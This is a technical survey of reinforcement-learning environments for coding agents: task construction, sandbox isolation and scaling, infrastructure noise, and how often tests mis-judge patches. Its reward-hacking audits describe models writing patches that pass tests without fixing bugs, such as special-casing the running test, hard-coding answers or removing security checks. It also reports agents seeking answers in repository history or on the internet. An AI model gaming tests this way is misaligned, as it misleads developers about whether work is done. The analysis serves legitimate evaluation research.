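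Newer synthetic tasks involve more than fixing a single bug. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), an agent writes a specification from a working repository, and the original code stays hidden as the reference. The pipeline uses only repositories whose tests all pass in a fresh container without network access, and it allows up to 12 rounds of repairs to each task.

### Vague issues, unrelated tests and flaky tests

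A contest author writes the statement and the tests together so that they match, but in a software project, a user may write the issue long before someone else writes the tests, and neither expects a stranger to solve the problem from the issue alone. So the tests may require something that the issue never mentions, often a name. For example, one issue in Guo and colleagues' benchmark asks Home Assistant's developers to support "significant change" for remote controls, and links to a documentation page. The accepted patch adds a file called `significant_change.py`. An agent that wrote equivalent code under another name would presumably fail the tests, and without network access it couldn't read the linked page.

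Other issues contradict the tests or give away the answer. Fu and colleagues describe an issue that asks for the full commit hash (the long code that identifies a commit) to be checked, although the test accepts its first seven characters. Another issue names the file and the text to change. After Fu and colleagues removed tasks that were unsolvable or too easy, about 9,000 of their 45,320 environments remained.

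Badertdinov and colleagues use three language models as judges and keep a task only if all three find the issue clear enough. This removed a fifth of the remaining tasks but probably missed many vague ones. When a single model applied their chosen prompt to issues that people had already rated, it caught only 10% of the under-specified ones, although 83% of the issues it flagged were under-specified. Requiring all three judges to approve should catch more.

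The alternative is to rewrite the issue. For KAT-Coder-V2.5, a model uses the gold patch and the tests to write a new description of the problem, the required behavior and the interfaces that a solution must respect. Zhao and colleagues' writing agent also sees the tests, so it can mention any new function that the tests call. However, a rewritten description can reveal the solution. When Badertdinov and colleagues generated 509 descriptions from pull requests, a model classified 23.0% as leaking some implementation detail and 2.4% as giving the solution away. Rewritten issues are also clearer than most real requests, so the policy gets less practice at working out what a user wants.

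Tests for unrelated changes cause a different problem. Suppose the pull request that fixes the Backspace crash also renames a menu and updates the menu's test. That test fails before the pull request and passes after it, so it becomes a fail-to-pass test, and a policy that fixes only the crash gets no reward. Fu and colleagues therefore have an agent pick out the tests that concern the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues instead run the full suite, because it catches patches that break other parts of the project. They label tasks that have suspicious tests, missing names or external links, so that developers can exclude those tasks. The labels appear to identify tasks that are harder to solve. With three attempts per task, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks but only 4% of a similar sample of labeled ones.

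Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code, for instance because they depend on timing or test order. Zhao and colleagues run the tests in a fixed order. Badertdinov and colleagues run each task three times and discard it if any result changes, which removed about 3% of the tasks that reached this check. Three runs catch only the most unreliable tests. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three times in a row, and during training it would then reject one correct patch in ten. Even rare failures add up under a binary reward. If each of 70 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, about 7% of correct patches earn 0.

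## What does it take to run millions of untrusted programs?

Developers build an environment once, but training starts a new copy of it for every attempt. An average training run at Amazon created about 26,000 sandboxes, according to *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's sandbox service.

A sandbox service needs to isolate each untrusted program so that it can't damage the machine or another attempt. It also needs to be fast, because expensive GPUs may sit idle until the rewards arrive. It should give the same program the same verdict on any machine and at any time. Every attempt should start with no files or running programs left over from an earlier one.

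Isolation matters even if no program is malicious. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe an agent whose ordinary text search set off a bug that crashed the operating system. Another agent ran a command whose endless output took up tens of gigabytes of storage.

### Five ways to isolate a program

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data over a network. Its requests to the kernel are known as system calls. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls and how much it allows.

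The lightest method runs programs on the machine's own kernel and limits what each one can see and use. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes such a sandbox for Python, which gives each program a restricted view of the system, an empty temporary file system, few privileges and a cap on resources. A container adds the complete file system stored in an image. It still uses the machine's kernel, so a kernel crash stops every container on that machine.

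gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. The substitute runs as an ordinary program and handles system calls itself, which leaves untrusted code much less of the real kernel to attack. A virtual machine goes further and simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. MicroVMs such as Firecracker simulate only the minimum of hardware, while full virtual machines can run Android or a graphical desktop.

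| Method | Kernel that answers the program | Main cost | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The machine's own | Weakest isolation | Contest problems |
| Container | The machine's own | Large images, shared crashes | Repository tasks |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute running as a program | Slower system calls, some incompatible software | Repository tasks with stronger isolation |
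| MicroVM | Its own, on minimal simulated hardware | More memory | Security tasks |
| Full virtual machine | Its own, on complete simulated hardware | Most memory and processor time | Android, graphics |

Practical constraints can matter as much as security. A microVM needs either direct access to a physical machine or a rented virtual machine that can run other virtual machines inside it. Amazon's service uses plain containers partly for this reason. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the service would stop a malicious program from attacking others running alongside it.

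Stronger isolation doesn't always mean a slower start. In tests by Yan and colleagues, three container systems took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to create a sandbox, while CubeSandbox, a microVM system, restored a smaller one from a saved snapshot in 0.08 seconds. CubeSandbox was less dependable in a burst of 10,000 requests, when 7,740 sandboxes became usable, but Yan and colleagues say they may have set it up poorly.

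### Can repository tasks do without containers?

The container images for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take up 605 GB of disk space. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Peking University, Ant Group and the University of Hong Kong, replace containers with process limits. They give each attempt a private directory and use kernel features to hide the machine's other files. Most Python projects can share one installation of Python and need only their own folder of libraries, typically about 100 MB.

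This reduced storage for SWE-smith from 295 GB to 13.5 GB and preparation time from about 89 seconds to 24. Yuan and colleagues trained three models with each method. The final scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the lighter sandbox didn't noticeably harm training.

The method works best for simple projects and moderate loads. Training used only the roughly 20,000 SWE-smith tasks that worked with the default installation commands. With 256 environments on one machine, an attempt took 551 seconds on average, compared with 431 with Docker containers. Some test suites didn't run properly, so the team excluded or waived the affected tests. As a result, the new sandbox accepted seven of one model's patches that the official containers rejected. Yuan and colleagues call their isolation less suitable for untrusted or malicious code. Every program a policy writes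 is untrusted, so this is a serious limitation on a machine shared with other users.

### A substitute kernel at Tencent

*Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Tencent chose gVisor over microVMs because it runs on ordinary rented machines and costs less. But gVisor's substitute kernel may not behave exactly like Linux, so a correct patch could fail a test.

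To measure this, they ran 74,379 tasks from ten datasets in both native containers and gVisor. In native containers, 86.78% of the tasks passed. In gVisor, 85.18% passed at first, and 86.91% passed after the team fixed the problems it found. For example, gVisor lacked a system call for copying part of a file, and it mishandled a call that programs use to wait for input, which made an idle terminal program use 97% of a processor core.

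Tencent engineers wrote the comparison for gVisor's own blog, but its paired design makes it fairly convincing. The averages leave out some differences, though. On one dataset of 7,046 tasks, the pass rate was still 26.8% with gVisor and 27.7% without it. Tan and colleagues also mention that system calls are slower in gVisor, but they don't give an overall measure of the slowdown.

About 13% of the tasks failed in both systems, for reasons including flaky tests and broken builds. A developer who tested only gVisor could easily have blamed it for these failures.

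### DeepSeek's four kinds of sandbox

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, doesn't settle on one method. It offers four, and whoever requests a sandbox chooses:

- FnCall, short for function call, handles brief jobs such as judging a contest program or running a GPU kernel. The jobs run in containers that already exist, so nothing has to start up. DSec cleans up after each job as well as it can.
- Containers handle most repository tasks.
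- MicroVMs handle security tasks and others that need stronger isolation.
- Full virtual machines handle Android, graphics and complete commercial operating systems.

DeepSeek also runs the FnCall and container sandboxes inside virtual machines, which puts a second barrier between the code and the physical machine.

One unit of DSec has about 160 machines with 30,000 processor cores in total. Huang and colleagues report that it serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 at once, and can create over 5,000 per second. At peak load, about 13 sandboxes share each core.

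One machine can run hundreds of sandboxes because they are idle most of the time. Each sandbox waits while the policy, which runs on separate GPUs, writes the next command. In a sample of Amazon's runs, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting this way. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. Suppose each sandbox requests four cores but uses an average of 5% of them, or 0.2 cores. A machine with 190 cores has room for 47 such sandboxes if all four cores are reserved for each, but 950 if space is allocated by average use. Allocating more capacity than the machine has is called overcommitting. DeepSeek has run as many as 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine.

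Overcommitting fails when too many sandboxes become active at once. In one test, chess-playing agents took 45% longer per step when other work filled half the machine. Giving the chess agents priority and keeping other work off the cores they were using reduced the slowdown to 17%.

Memory is harder to share than processor time because a waiting sandbox still keeps its files and running programs in memory. DSec's 250 TB of memory comes to about 660 MB for each of 380,000 sandboxes, while the example request in the report is for 4 GB. MicroVMs waste some memory because the host machine and the microVM can each keep a copy of the same file data. Sharing one copy reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test.

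Amazon reserves the full amount for every sandbox instead. A sample of its sandboxes used only 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had requested. But Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost just 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same training runs. Heavy sharing therefore saves money at DeepSeek's scale, but training doesn't require it.

### Loading only what a program reads

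A sandbox usually can't start until the machine has copied its whole image. Keeping copies on every machine doesn't help DeepSeek much, because the environments it used in a single week took up over 130 TB and the typical container image served only three sandboxes per job. But programs read only a small part of an image (4% to 13% in a sample covering five languages), so DSec leaves images in shared storage and fetches each part when a program first reads it.

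Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 containers on ten machines. When images were loaded on demand, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when every image was already on the local disks. When whole images were copied first, the tasks took over 60 minutes, 1.71 times as long. The test cluster was much smaller than the production system and ran DeepSeek's own mix of tasks, so the speedup may differ elsewhere.

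### Saving work when training stops

DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. The median container runs for 17 minutes and some run for over three hours, so discarding unfinished attempts would be wasteful.

At first, the program that passes messages between the policy and the sandbox ran inside the training job and stopped when the job did. To continue an interrupted attempt, DeepSeek had to rebuild its progress from a log of earlier commands and their results. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, this program runs on DSec beside the sandbox, and a restarted training job only has to reconnect.

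DSec also frees memory during the interruption. It freezes each container and moves its memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and shuts it down. The next command resumes the sandbox in the same state.

### How much time do sandboxes cost?

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) measured how long an attempt spends on its environment, excluding the model and the reward. The study ran fixed sequences of commands in a single container, a commercial hosted sandbox, containers managed by Kubernetes (software that spreads containers over many machines) and a cloud virtual machine. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the job included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the ratio fell to about 1.9.

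An attempt with 150 steps took 23.4 seconds on the fastest option and 42.5 on the slowest. Over a million attempts, the difference is 5,316 hours of machine time. The hosted sandbox, which the paper doesn't name, had the fastest start. All five authors work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated from price lists that a sandbox with two processors and 8 GB of memory costs $0.23 an hour at Daytona or its competitor E2B. Running one with their own free software would cost $0.11 an hour on rented machines, or $0.02 on discounted machines that the cloud company can reclaim at any time. The team, from Microsoft Research and two universities, has its own system to promote, but the two papers together suggest that hosted services offer convenience and a quick start at a higher price.

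Neither comparison measures how much faster a model would train. The 19-second difference is about 2% of the median life of a DeepSeek container. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps and found that waiting for the sandboxes in which agents work took at most 0.9% of the time. Waiting for newly created grading sandboxes took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running one test suite took 8% to 11%. Amazon's system hides some delays by updating the model with finished attempts while others are still running, so a system that waits for every attempt would lose more time.

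### Judging quickly and accurately

Contest problems have short attempts but many tests, so judging them quickly matters more. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, judges many programs at once and also runs each program's tests in parallel. On one 64-core machine, it judged 8,192 problems in 208 seconds, compared with 331 seconds for the existing code in verl, a training framework. Three machines took 132 seconds, which is only 1.6 times as fast as one.

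ScaleBox also handles problems with several correct outputs. A language model judged that 14.6% of 34,757 problems needed a checker. For those problems, exact comparison rejected 59% of the reference solutions. ScaleBox first tries a comparison that ignores spacing and small numerical differences, and runs the slower checker only if that comparison fails.

Language models write the checkers, and ScaleBox keeps a checker only if it accepts the reference solution and rejects an empty or known wrong output. On 27 difficult problems, checkers written by four models accepted 90% to 96% of correct programs and rejected 84% to 89% of wrong ones. The checkers therefore replace many false negatives with fewer false positives.

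Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with and without these checkers. The table gives pass@1 on two versions of LiveCodeBench:

| Training problems | Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.1% | 27.2% |
| 1,200 that need checkers | Comparison only | 27.2% | 27.9% |
| 1,200 that need checkers | With checkers | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| 26,000 of all kinds | Comparison only | 37.2% | 34.1% |
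| 26,000 of all kinds | With checkers | 38.2% | 36.0% |

The small set exaggerates the benefit because the team chose problems whose reference solutions failed the comparison. The full set is closer to normal training. About 11% of its problems needed checkers, and the gain there was one to two points.

### When the machine changes the verdict

A correct program can fail because of the machine it runs on. Suppose a Backspace program needs 1.5 seconds on an otherwise idle machine, within the 2-second limit. If it shares a core with another program, it may take 3 seconds and time out. If two of eight attempts are correct and one of those two times out, the timed-out program gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, and training makes a correct solution less likely.

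Tight time limits make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* compares the verdicts of two execution systems on the same programs. With a limit of 10 seconds the verdicts nearly agree, but with 0.1 seconds one system passes many more programs than the other. Rewards for speed need machines with even less variation in run time.

Load can also expose faults in a test or build that rarely matter otherwise. Tan and colleagues describe an Android build in which one process deleted a directory while another was still writing to it. The build often failed in gVisor, where slower system calls left more time for this conflict to occur, but it also failed in five of seven runs in a native container. Splitting the command into two steps fixed the problem.

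Memory limits have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. When the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory or processor allocation, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. Errors fell to 2.1% with three times the allocation and to 0.5% with no limit. The same model scored six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one. Scores hardly changed up to three times the allocation, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model could use methods that needed the extra resources, such as installing large libraries.

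Leftover state and failed services can change a verdict even when speed stays the same. Restoring a repository's files doesn't remove packages that an earlier attempt installed elsewhere or programs it left running. If a package server goes down, an agent may fail because it can't install a library it needs. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says that commands and their outputs could become misaligned, which could leave an agent with about 40 empty replies in a row. In a sample of early attempts, the sandbox caused at least one failure in roughly 16%. The team had been adjusting its training algorithm because the reward rose too slowly, but the sandboxes were causing much of the problem.

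### How developers protect the reward

Some remedies prevent failures. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a certain amount of memory and killing the container only when it uses well over that amount, about three times as much for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's approach to set its time, processor and memory limits, and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. *LEGO-RL* gives each stage of an attempt its own time limit, so that one stuck stage doesn't delay the whole batch. Spreading requests over time helps too. When Yan and colleagues asked an open-source sandbox manager for 10,000 sandboxes at once, only 1,124 became usable. After they slowed the requests and added retries, all 10,000 did.

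Amazon normally grades in a fresh sandbox. Before training, it checks that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails, under the same conditions as the training run. The empty-patch check excluded two tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Reusing a grading sandbox requires comparing it with its original state. Only 8 of 64,199 such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified called for a new sandbox, but 23.7% of those on SWE-Gym did.

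When infrastructure fails, the training system should not treat the attempt as a wrong answer. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards attempts with an explicit sandbox failure and leaves them out of the group average. *Code-A1* (2026) checks its sandboxes every 30 seconds, restarts broken ones and tries a failed execution up to five times, then gives a reward of 0 if there is still no response. That does no harm if the whole group gets 0, but if other attempts passed, the affected attempt would count as a failure. Discarding it is safer, although this can also let a program that broke the sandbox itself avoid a penalty.

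Better grading infrastructure doesn't guarantee a better model. In six paired training runs, Yan and colleagues combined task checks, stricter access control and the reuse of grading sandboxes, and the resulting models scored 2.3 percentage points lower on held-out tasks. The pool of grading sandboxes was so small that half the gradings had to wait for a new one. This may explain the lower scores, but the experiment can't identify the cause because several things changed together.

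### Restricting files and networks

Agents have sometimes looked for answers outside the task. When Cursor, which sells a coding model, sealed repository histories and restricted internet access, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

DSec limits which files and internal communication channels an agent's processes can use, even if they run with administrator rights. It gives every sandbox a list of permitted network destinations. A task might allow downloads of Python packages but not JavaScript ones, and the list can change between stages. Agents that build environments use different accounts from the agents that later work in them. DSec also removes leftover build data so that reference answers don't end up in the image.

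LEGO-RL controls the network rules from a separate process that the agent can't modify. It hides the repository's history while the agent works and restores it for grading if the tests need it. Amazon's sandboxes accept commands only from callers with a secret token, so unrelated programs can't alter a grading run.

Developers also have to test these restrictions. Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes in one live check could reach the internet despite being labelled as blocked, because the standard software applied the label without installing the rules to enforce it. Blocking the network can also make correct patches fail. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and 15 changed verdict, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. LEGO-RL reduces this problem by packing everything the tests need into the image.

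## How often do the tests give the wrong verdict?

Even if the sandbox works perfectly, the tests can be wrong about a program. A test suite is a classifier, a procedure that sorts things into groups, and its two groups are the programs it accepts and those it rejects. Comparing its verdicts with the truth gives four outcomes:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | True positive | False negative |
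| Program is wrong | False positive | True negative |

The Backspace program that only checks whether s ends with t is a false positive if the tests accept it, and a correct program rejected for printing "yes" in lowercase is a false negative.

Two ratios summarize these errors. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept:

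$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN},$$

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. When precision is low, many rewards go to wrong programs. When recall is low, many correct programs get nothing.

### Why hard problems have the least reliable rewards

Precision depends on the policy as well as on the tests. Suppose the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and the policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct. The tests accept 95 of the correct programs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 185 rewarded programs, or 51%, are correct. In general,

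$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f},$$

where p is the share of the policy's programs that are correct, r is the recall and f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The table keeps r at 95% and f at 10% and changes only p:

| Correct among all programs | Correct among accepted programs (precision) | Correct among rejected programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
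| 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 99% | 33% |

On a hard problem, nearly every program is wrong, so the wrong programs that pass the tests can outnumber the correct ones even if the tests pass only a small fraction of wrong programs. If 1% of programs are correct, the tests must reject about 99.9% of the wrong ones for 90% of the passing programs to be correct. When a strong policy attempts an easy problem, the rewards are reliable, but many of the programs that get no reward are correct.

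### Contest problems

Li and colleagues made an early estimate of these errors while building AlphaCode. From each dataset they took 50 problems that a model with 1 billion parameters had solved according to the tests. They then read one accepted program for each problem:

| Dataset | Accepted programs that were wrong | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 70% |
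| HumanEval | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, before adding tests and removing poorly tested problems | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 4% | 46% |

The extra tests in CodeContests caught most of the wrong answers but few of the slow programs. He et al. later cited the 46% as programs that are correct but too slow, but that figure includes the 4% that were wrong. About 42% were only too slow.

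The first column is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or 1 minus the precision, though Li and colleagues call it a false positive rate. It therefore depends on the model that wrote the programs. This model was weak, and it had up to 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests. A stronger model with fewer attempts would probably have had a smaller share of false positives. The 60% for APPS also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because the sample was only 50 programs.

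He et al. ran a larger comparison on 1,253 problems from Codeforces and the Japanese contest site AtCoder. Three models wrote ten programs for each problem. The team used the contests' own verdicts to determine which programs were correct. AtCoder once published its official tests, and a partial copy survives on GitHub, so the team ran those tests themselves. They submitted the Codeforces programs to the site by hand.

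The researchers couldn't submit every program. They submitted 5% of the programs for Codeforces problems on which the three test collections agreed, and 50% for problems on which the collections disagreed. At least one collection must be wrong when they disagree, so the sample contains unusually many errors. This makes the results better for comparing collections than for estimating how often errors occur in ordinary training.

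The table gives the precision of TACO's tests. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese practice site, which has seven:

| Author of the programs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 96% | 76% | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 93% | 87% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 91% | 63% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the 7B model's accepted programs were wrong or too slow. The tests and problems were the same for all three models, so the differences within each column must come from the programs. The formula predicts these differences if the stronger models write correct programs more often.

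He and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that weaker programmers more often choose a method that works but is too slow. About 30% of the models' incorrect programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of those written by people. In one AtCoder problem, for example, the program must compute the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The 7B model's program multiplied every pair, which takes about 20 billion multiplications for the longest list. A short formula gives the same answer after one pass through the list. TACO's tests contained only short lists, so the slow program passed.

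TACO's tests also rejected 21% to 25% of the correct programs, depending on the model. One problem is to divide one number by another, with an error of up to 0.001 allowed. A correct program printed ten decimal places and failed because TACO compared the answers as text.

### Repository tasks that accept wrong patches

Repository tasks have no contest site to supply official verdicts, so *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses the gold patch as the standard. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model acts as an attacker and writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Besides the issue, the attacker can read the fail-to-pass tests and up to 30 lines from the start of the gold patch. Rajan then runs the more promising patches in the task's Docker image.

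The attacker's passing patch may actually fix the bug, so Rajan compares each passing patch with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and labels the inputs that the issue mentions. A task counts as hackable if a passing patch and the gold patch give different results on at least one input.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input from the issue |
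|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the accepted patches are plainly wrong. One changes astropy, an astronomy library, so that the fix applies only when one of two test functions is running. Another makes the web framework Django return the word "memoryview" for every input of a certain type, whatever data it holds.

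Other differences are debatable. In one Django task, the gold patch handles every kind of empty collection, but the issue mentions only an empty list. A patch that handles only the empty list counts as different, although it does what the issue asked. Rajan also read the first attacker's passing patches. Counting only those that looked like real hacks lowers the rate from 22.4% of tasks to 16.3%.

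Comparing passing patches with the gold patch matters even more when the attacker can't see the gold patch. In those runs, 31% of the passing patches matched it except for details such as spacing. The attacker may have reproduced the fix from its training data, or fixing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass the tests. An audit without the comparison would have counted these patches as hacks.

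The sample is too small and narrow to give a precise rate. The 49 tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 repositories. Even if they were a random sample, the 22.4% would be consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 36%. The result also depends heavily on the attacker. A policy in training doesn't see the gold patch, so the 32.0% is more relevant to training than the 57.8%.

### How many rewarded patches are wrong?

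A task can be hackable even if no policy ever exploits it, so these percentages don't measure the precision of the rewards. Rajan estimated their precision using 5,016 published rollouts that the SWE-smith project had used to train a model by imitation, all chosen because their patches passed the tests. Rajan left out patches identical to the reference solution and ran 873 others, one per task, alongside that solution.

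Of the 873 patches, 530 gave a different result on some input, and 169 did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each of the 169 with the issue and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 to have harmless differences, such as a change in order or formatting, and couldn't decide on 18. A second model agreed on 56 of those 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

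One wrong fix detected the random numbers that the test used and looked up the answers in a table written into the patch. Another removed security checks from a login system. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch differed from the reference solution because it followed the issue more closely.

The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 patches from R2E-Gym. In Open-SWE-Traces, a collection that NVIDIA released in October 2026, a similar procedure found 9 wrong fixes among 384 patches, or 2.3%. In two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

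These rates are far below the share of hackable tasks because the policies were trying to solve the problem, not to break the tests. The rates are uncertain because no person labeled the training patches, and models from one family both wrote the inputs and judged the results. The inputs could also miss differences. But leaving out patches identical to the reference solution makes the rates slightly higher than they would be for all rewarded patches.

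Another audit, *TestJack* (2026), found many more errors. It examined 4,487 passing attempts by strong models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, on five benchmarks. It generated new tests from each task's stated requirements, kept those that the reference solution passed, and reviewed every failure. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts violated a requirement, and counting them as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

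Both audits include DeepSWE, a benchmark designed to avoid weak tests. *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of passing attempts there, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%). The audits covered different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how they defined an error. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to *TestJack*'s figure. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, found 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The 0.9% is therefore a cautious minimum. The 43.5% is harder to interpret because a requirement can often be read in more than one way.

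Careful repair doesn't remove the problem either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version. Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Rajan also had models write tests to block such patches, but most of the new tests rejected the gold patch.

### Tests that reject correct work

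Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't request. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

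One task is to make pylint's diagram tool read Python type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. Another task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems. The prompt describes only one, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model found difficult, and bad tests are one cause of difficulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. That is still a high rate for a benchmark on which three engineers had checked every task in 2024, and nobody could review 100,000 training tasks so closely.

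Tests of this kind may also reward memory of a project's history. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added it around version 4.1. A policy with such knowledge can earn a reward that an equally good programmer without it would miss.

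OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Many of these tasks had overly strict tests, which can reject correct fixes, or prompts that left out a requirement. The engineers chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

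OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it sells models that these benchmarks score. But *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that also found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

A smaller check of SWE-bench Verified found far fewer false negatives. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, project maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's patches came from several models, some much weaker. Weak models fail mostly because their patches are wrong. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks, and flawed tests account for a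 larger share of the remaining failures.

### What tests don't check

In the main part of METR's study, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness and still found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

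Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were ordinary false positives. Others worked, but the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

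*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to measure these missing qualities. The coding company Cognition built it with maintainers of 36 projects. Besides running tests, it checks whether a patch changes only what it needs to, follows the project's style and includes useful tests of its own. One task asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output matches the preferred version's, so a test of the output can't distinguish the two. But if someone later sends warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer considered this serious enough to block the patch.

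Reviewers' opinions aren't a perfect measure of quality either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they were to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For changes that reorganize code without altering its behavior, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. These ratings may partly reflect distrust of AI, which METR avoided by hiding who wrote each patch.

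Actual merge decisions can be more lenient. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring pull requests it studied. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from the code-quality checker pylint. Some introduced possible security problems, and reviewers merged them without any visible discussion of security.

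## How can models write tests that are good enough to train on?

To write a useful test, a model has to find an input that makes wrong programs fail, and it has to know the correct output for that input. For most contest problems, finding the input is harder, because a correct program already exists and can be run to get the output. For a problem that a model invented, nobody has a correct program, so the expected output may be wrong.

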